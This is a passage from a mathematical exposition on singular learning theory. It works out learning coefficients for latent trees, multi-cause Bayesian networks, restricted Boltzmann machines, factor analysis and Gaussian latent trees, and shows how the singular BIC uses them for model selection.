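In a larger group, the value L/4 comes from making many effects moderately small rather than a few exactly zero. Every path between two ends of the group passes through exactly two of its outermost edges. If the effects of all L outermost edges are at most ε^(1/4), every covariance is at most about √ε, and K is at most about ε. The set of such parameters has volume about ε^(L/4). The preprint uses a Newton polyhedron to prove that no other arrangement gives a smaller exponent, apart from the exception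 at the root.

The smallest tree with two hidden nodes has four leaves. Leaves 1 and 2 are attached to the root a, leaves 3 and 4 to a second hidden node b, and an edge joins a to b. The tree has 11 parameters, so d/2 = 5.5.

| Correlated leaves | ℓ₂ | ℓ₃ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 | 2 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Only 1 with 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.25 |
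| Only 3 with 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the third row, the parameters must match four means and two covariances, and the edge between a and b must have no effect. These seven conditions give λ = 3.5.

The fourth and fifth rows differ only because a is the root. If only leaves 3 and 4 are correlated, a must transmit no information. Setting its single probability to zero achieves this and adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient. If only leaves 1 and 2 are correlated, b must transmit no information. Because b has two probabilities, one for each value of a, setting both to zero would add 1, while making its three edge effects small adds only 3/4.

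The first five rows have m = 1. The preprint does not determine m for the last row, but the volume of the region K < ε gives m = 5. Many combinations of small probabilities and small edge effects satisfy the conditions there, and their volumes scale with the same power of ε.

The position of the root changes λ even though it does not change which distributions the tree can represent. For three independent leaves around one hidden node, λ is 2 if the hidden node is the root and 9/4 if a leaf is the root. A flat prior on the parameters of one version is not flat in the parameters of the other, and the two flat priors put different amounts of mass near independence.

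Unneeded hidden nodes also add more to λ in a tree than in naive Bayes, which is a star. With 20 independent leaves, λ is 10.5 for the star and 15 for a tree whose inner nodes have three neighbours. One zero probability disables the star's only hidden node, whereas the tree has 18 hidden nodes to disable. Both values are far below d/2, which is 20.5 for the star and 37.5 for the tree.

### Several hidden causes

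In *Stochastic complexity of Bayesian networks* (2012), K independent hidden nodes are the parents of the observed variables, and the k-th hidden node has T_k states. Each combination of hidden states has its own distribution over the observed variables, with p parameters. If these variables are independent given the hidden states, an observed variable with Y values contributes Y − 1 to p. The total is

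d = (T₁ − 1) + … + (T_K − 1) + pT₁T₂⋯T_K.

The product makes d grow quickly, and the paper gives upper bounds on the penalty for this model. We can obtain one such bound by the same argument as for mixtures. Suppose that the true distribution needs only S_k states of the k-th hidden node. Setting the probabilities of the redundant states to zero leaves every combination that contains such a state free, so

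λ ≤ ½[(T₁ − 1) + … + (T_K − 1) + pS₁S₂⋯S_K].

A network with two hidden diseases, each present or absent, and ten binary symptoms has ten parameters for each of the four disease combinations and one for each disease, so d = 42 and d/2 = 21. If one disease explains all the symptoms, then S₁ = 2 and S₂ = 1, and the bound is (1 + 1 + 20)/2 = 11. At n = 1000, this bound limits the penalty to about 76, while BIC gives 145. If the symptoms are independent, the bound is 6.

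A single hidden class with four states has as many combinations as the two diseases, but its bound for independent symptoms is 6.5. The single class has three redundant probabilities to set to zero, while the two diseases have only two.

For one hidden node with two states, the bound is (2M + 1)/2 whenever the true distribution needs both states. If only two features depend on the hidden node, the exact value is 1 less than the bound.

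In a hidden Markov model, the hidden state changes at random from one time step to the next, and each observation depends on the current state. Watanabe's *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* lists these models among those with known results. For independent sequences with a fixed initial state and p observation parameters for each of the model's H states, forbidding transitions from the H0 true states to the redundant ones gives λ ≤ H0(H + p − 1)/2. This bound is H0/H times d/2, where d is the number of parameters.

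### Restricted Boltzmann machines

A Boltzmann machine is a network of binary units whose connections have no direction. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, connections run only between M visible units and H hidden units. If the units take the values 1 and −1 and have no biases, the probability of visible states x and hidden states h is proportional to

exp(Σ w_ij x_i h_j),

with one weight w_ij for each pair of a visible and a hidden unit. Hence d = MH. Summing over the hidden states makes the probability of x proportional to the product of the H factors cosh(w_1j x₁ + … + w_Mj x_M). A hidden unit with zero weights contributes the factor 1 and has no effect.

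*Stochastic Complexity and Generalization Error of a Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (Aoyagi, 2010) studies the machine's generalization error through the poles of its zeta function. For a machine with one hidden unit, we can find λ directly from the naive Bayes calculation.

Let β_i = tanh(w_i). Every visible unit has mean zero, and the covariance of units i and j is β_iβ_j. The machine is therefore a naive Bayes model whose classes each have probability ½ and whose means are fixed. When the true distribution is uniform, every product β_iβ_j must be zero, and K is equivalent to the sum of β_i²β_j² over all pairs. This is the function we blew up above, with coefficient M/4. For M ≥ 3, the values are:

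| True distribution | λ | λ for M = 3 | Penalty at n = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more visible units depend on the hidden unit | M/2 | 1.5 | 10.4 |
| Exactly two do | (M − 1)/2 | 1 | 6.9 |
| Uniform | M/4 | 0.75 | 5.2 |

In the middle row, the product of two β's must have the right value and the other M − 2 weights must be zero. The BIC penalty for M = 3 is 10.4 in every row.

If we add a bias to every unit, the machine with one hidden unit has 2M + 1 parameters and represents the same distributions as naive Bayes, as long as no probability is 0 or 1. Yet λ differs when the visible units are independent. In naive Bayes, the smallest λ comes from giving one class probability zero. The Boltzmann machine would need an infinite bias to do this, which a bounded parameter domain excludes. Its weights have to be small instead, and λ = M/2 + M/4 = 3M/4. For ten visible units this is 7.5,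 compared with 5.5 for naive Bayes.

For several hidden units without biases, an upper bound follows from the same scaling. Suppose that the true distribution needs H0 hidden units. We keep those weights within about √ε of their true values and the weights of the redundant units below ε^(1/4). Since cosh is flat at zero, a redundant unit then changes the probabilities by only about √ε. Therefore

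λ ≤ MH0/2 + M(H − H0)/4 = M(H + H0)/4.

Each redundant hidden unit adds at most M/4 to the learning coefficient, half of what it adds to d/2. With M = 10 visible units, five hidden units and a true distribution that needs only two hidden units, the upper bound on the coefficient is 17.5 and d/2 is 25.

When there are many hidden units, they can also cancel one another. For a uniform true distribution and small weights, the leading condition on visible units i and k is

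w_i1w_k1 + … + w_iHw_kH = 0.

The terms can have either sign, so the weights need not be as small as ε^(1/4). If they are of size ε^(1/8), the fourth-order terms are already about √ε and impose no further restriction. The M(M − 1)/2 sums over pairs must shrink by another factor of ε^(1/4) each. For H ≥ M this gives

λ ≤ MH/8 + M(M − 1)/8 = M(H + M − 1)/8.

With ten visible and 100 hidden units, this bound is 136.25. The bound without cancellation is 250, and d/2 is 500.

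## Factor analysis and Gaussian trees

Factor analysis explains the correlations among M observed variables by a few hidden normal variables, called factors. For example, scores on ten school tests may be correlated because they all depend on one general ability. Each observed variable is a weighted sum of H independent standard normal factors, plus independent normal noise. If the M×H matrix A holds the weights, or loadings, and the diagonal matrix D holds the noise variances, the observed variables have the covariance matrix

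Σ = D + AAᵀ.

We take all means to be zero. Unknown means would add M/2 to every coefficient in this section. The true covariance matrix has the same form with H0 factors, where H0 is the smallest number of factors that reproduces it.

The model has d = M(H + 1) parameters, but rotating the factors changes A without changing AAᵀ. Rotations of H factors have H(H − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, so the model's covariance matrices form a set of dimension

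M(H + 1) − H(H − 1)/2,

or M(M + 1)/2, the number of distinct entries in Σ, if that is smaller. BIC for factor analysis uses this dimension instead of d. With one factor there is no rotation, and both counts are 2M.

### One factor

The divergence K between two normal distributions with mean zero is equivalent to the sum of the squared errors in the entries of Σ. Suppose that the model has one factor, with loadings a₁, …, a_M, and that the observed variables are in fact independent, so the true Σ is diagonal. The model's covariance of variables i and j is a_i a_j, which must be zero. Its variance for variable i is the noise variance plus a_i². We can use the error x_i in this variance as a coordinate in place of the noise variance. K is then equivalent to

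x₁² + … + x_M² + (the sum of a_i²a_j² over all pairs).

The x's contribute M/2. The sum over pairs has the same form as in the naive Bayes model, so its coefficient is M/4. The total is

λ = M/2 + M/4 = 3M/4,

with m = 1 for M ≥ 3, while d/2 = M.

For M ≥ 3, the posterior concentrates where all M loadings are moderately small, of order n^(−1/4), and not where all but one are close to zero.

If the factor affects two or more variables, we can count conditions as in the naive Bayes model. Drton and colleagues prove all three values:

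| Variables that depend on the factor | λ | λ for M = 10 | Penalty at n = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | M | 10 | 69.1 |
| Two | M − 1/2 | 9.5 | 65.6 |
| None | 3M/4 | 7.5 | 51.8 |

For ten independent binary features, the naive Bayes model has λ = 5.5, because one state of its hidden class can have probability zero. In factor analysis, a factor has a fixed variance of 1, so changing its loadings is the only way to remove its influence.

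### Several factors

For a model with H factors and a generic true covariance matrix with H0 factors, *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* gives

λ = [M(H + 2) + H0(M − H + 1)]/4, with m = 1.

With H = 1 and H0 = 0 this is 3M/4, as calculated above. The formula is easier to interpret as

λ = ½[M(H0 + 1) − H0(H0 − 1)/2] + (M − H0)(H − H0)/4.

The first part is half the dimension of the model with H0 factors. Each redundant factor adds (M − H0)/4, because a rotation can set H0 of its M loadings to zero and each of the others contributes 1/4.

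"Generic" excludes covariance matrices that satisfy certain additional polynomial equations. These exceptions have zero volume among the matrices with H0 factors. For H0 = 1, a matrix is generic if all its off-diagonal entries are nonzero. This condition excludes the case where the factor affects only two variables, in which λ for the one-factor model is M − 1/2 instead of M.

The coefficient in this theorem is λ itself, not the doubled threshold that Drton and colleagues use for ideals.

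For ten variables, the values are:

| H | λ, H0 = 0 | λ, H0 = 1 | Half the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 12.25 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 16.75 | 22 |
| 6 | 20 | 21.25 | 27.5 |
| 8 | 25 | 25.75 | 27.5 |

If the true model has one factor, adding a second raises λ by 2.25 and half the dimension by 4.5. At n = 1000, the Bayesian penalty for the second factor is therefore 15.5, and the BIC penalty is 31.1.

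### Upper bound and exact value

The proof of the upper bound rotates the factors so that H0 of them reproduce the true covariance matrix and the others affect only the last M − H0 variables. Each error in Σ is then a sum of two terms, one from each group. As in non-negative matrix factorization, the sum of the two groups' coefficients is an upper bound. The first group contributes half the dimension of the H0-factor model. In the second, (M − H0)(H − H0) loadings must be small, and K is of fourth order in them.

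For H0 = 0, Drton and colleagues prove that the bound is exact when H ≤ M − 2. They blow up the point where all MH loadings are zero. One loading becomes u and the others become multiples of it, so the part of K that comes from the covariances acquires the factor u⁴. The Jacobian is u^(MH−1), and the ratio is MH/4. In the factor that remains, the covariances of one variable with the M − 1 others can serve as coordinates. What is left is the same problem with one variable and one factor fewer. By induction, this remaining factor has the coefficient

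(M − 1)/2 + (M − 1)(H − 1)/4 = (M − 1)(H + 1)/4.

This exceeds MH/4 when H ≤ M − 2, so the smaller value MH/4 counts, and the variances add M/2.

The condition on H has a geometric reason. All covariances are zero when the rows of A are perpendicular to one another, and H-dimensional space can contain at most H nonzero perpendicular rows. Cancellation between factors therefore requires the other M − H rows to be zero. For ten variables and four factors, the zero rows impose 24 conditions and the right angles impose 6, which together would contribute 15 to the learning coefficient. Making all 40 loadings small contributes only 10. In reduced-rank regression, where the two matrices vary independently, cancellation contributes much less.

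A similar induction gives the exact value for H0 = 1 and H ≤ M − 2. For H0 = H, the true parameters of a generic matrix form a smooth set, and λ is half the dimension.

The formula cannot be exact for every H0 and every H up to M, although Drton and colleagues state that it is. For three variables, two factors and H0 = 1, it gives 3.5, while their separate result for one true factor gives 3. For five variables, three factors and H0 = 2, it gives 7.75, but λ is at most 7.5. This bound holds because some true parameters use all three factors, and small changes to these parameters can move all 15 entries of Σ independently.

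The general proof represents each noise variance as its true value plus a square, which excludes noise variances below the true values. But when a redundant factor gains loadings, the noise variances must fall to keep the total variances at their true values. Excluding part of a neighbourhood can raise the learning coefficient, so the calculation gives only an upper bound. The exact value is therefore still open for H0 between 2 and H − 1, though the formula may well be right when H is small compared with M.

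### Using the values to choose a model

The singular BIC needs λ and m for each pair of a model i and a smaller model j that may contain the truth. With these values, Imai writes the approximate marginal likelihood of model i as

L_ij = (maximum likelihood of model i) × n^(−λ_ij) (log n)^(m_ij − 1).

The score S_i of model i is a weighted average of L_ij over j, including j = i. When all models have equal prior probability, the weights are proportional to the scores S_j. S_i appears on both sides of this definition, so we start with the smallest model and solve one quadratic equation for each larger one. The singular BIC is log S_i.

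Suppose that we have 1000 observations of ten variables, and that the maximum log-likelihood is 25 higher with one factor than with none. The model without factors has λ = 5. BIC subtracts an additional 5 log n = 34.5 for the factor, so the one-factor model scores 9.5 lower and BIC selects no factor. If we set S₀ = 1, then L₁₀ is e^(25 − 17.3), or about 2277, and L₁₁ is almost zero. The equation is then approximately S₁² + S₁ = 2277, so S₁ is about 47. Its logarithm is 3.9, which is higher than log S₀ = 0, so the singular BIC selects one factor.

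In factor analysis, the maximum likelihood can safely replace the likelihood of the true distribution, because the ratio of the two stays bounded in probability. Drton and Plummer point out that in normal mixtures with unbounded means, the logarithm of this ratio can grow like log log n.

BIC can still select the right number of factors as the sample size goes to infinity. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves this under explicit assumptions about the covariance matrices and BIC's measure of complexity. Many other penalties are also consistent in this sense. The exact λ matters for approximating posterior probabilities and for which model is selected at a realistic sample size.

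### Gaussian latent trees

A one-factor model is a star, with the factor at the centre and the observed variables as leaves. A Gaussian latent tree also has observed leaves but may have several hidden inner nodes, and all its variables are jointly normal. Each edge has a correlation between −1 and 1, and the correlation of two leaves is the product of the edge correlations along the path between them. The parameters are the variances of the M leaves and one correlation per edge.

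Drton, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Marginal likelihood and model selection for Gaussian latent tree and forest models*, show that λ depends only on which leaves are uncorrelated under the true distribution. To calculate it, we keep the edges that lie on a path between two correlated leaves and delete the rest. Hidden nodes that lose all their edges disappear, while leaves always remain. Let E be the number of edges kept, T the number of hidden nodes with exactly two kept edges, and W the number of ends of deleted edges that are attached to a remaining node. Then

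λ = (M + E − T)/2 + W/4.

The first term is half the dimension of the model for the remaining forest, which is a collection of separate trees. The formula subtracts T because a node with two edges affects the leaves only through the product of its two correlations. If every hidden node of the original tree has at least three neighbours, m = 1. The result extends to models that are forests, since the coefficients of separate trees add. Drton and colleagues define their coefficient as 2λ.

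Consider a tree in which leaves 1 and 2 are attached to a hidden node a, leaves 3 and 4 are attached to a hidden node b, and an edge joins a to b. Suppose that only leaves 1 and 2 are correlated. The four variances and the product of the correlations on the edges from a to leaves 1 and 2 must match their true values. These five conditions contribute 5/2. Let x be the correlation on the edge between a and b, and y and z the correlations on the edges from b to leaves 3 and 4. The remaining correlations between leaves are zero when xy, xz and yz are all zero. This is the one-factor problem with three loadings, which contributes 3/4. The total is λ = 13/4, compared with 9/2 for half the number of parameters.

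The formula gives the same value, because the three deleted edges have three ends at remaining nodes: one at a, one at leaf 3 and one at leaf 4. The other patterns for this tree are:

| Correlated leaves | E | T | W | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Only 1 with 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.25 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

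The general proof also separates the correlations that must have a nonzero value from the products that must be zero. The nonzero correlations contribute half the codimension of a smooth set. The products are monomials, so their Newton polyhedron gives the exact coefficient.

When all leaves are independent, only the M edges at the leaves have an end at a remaining node, so λ = 3M/4 for any tree whose hidden nodes have at least three neighbours. With 20 leaves, λ is 15 for both the star and a tree with 18 hidden nodes, although half the dimension is 20 for the star and 28.5 for the other tree. When the edges at the leaves have small correlations, the inner edges can take any values. In trees of binary variables, by contrast, λ depends on the shape of the tree and the position of the root, because a binary hidden node can become constant.

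Drton and colleagues test the singular BIC on a tree with five leaves and three hidden nodes. In the true distribution, one leaf is independent of the others, and every remaining edge has correlation 0.6. Each criterion chooses among the 34 forests obtained by deleting edges from the tree. They draw 100 samples of each size n. At n = 75, the singular BIC selects the true forest more often than any other, whereas BIC still tends to choose a forest that is too simple at n = 125.

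The full tree has λ = 5.5 under this true distribution, but BIC uses 6 in its place. The true forest has λ = 5, so the singular BIC penalizes the unnecessary edge less than BIC does. The singular BIC occasionally selects the full tree, which BIC never does.

They also generate 50 random trees with 10 or 11 leaves, and choose true forests about halfway between complete independence and the full tree. The singular BIC finds the true forest more often in smaller samples, and BIC does slightly better in very large ones. These results depend on the choice of true forest, because BIC's penalty is always at least as large as the singular BIC's. BIC therefore finds the true forest more often when all leaves are independent, and the singular BIC does so when the full tree is true.
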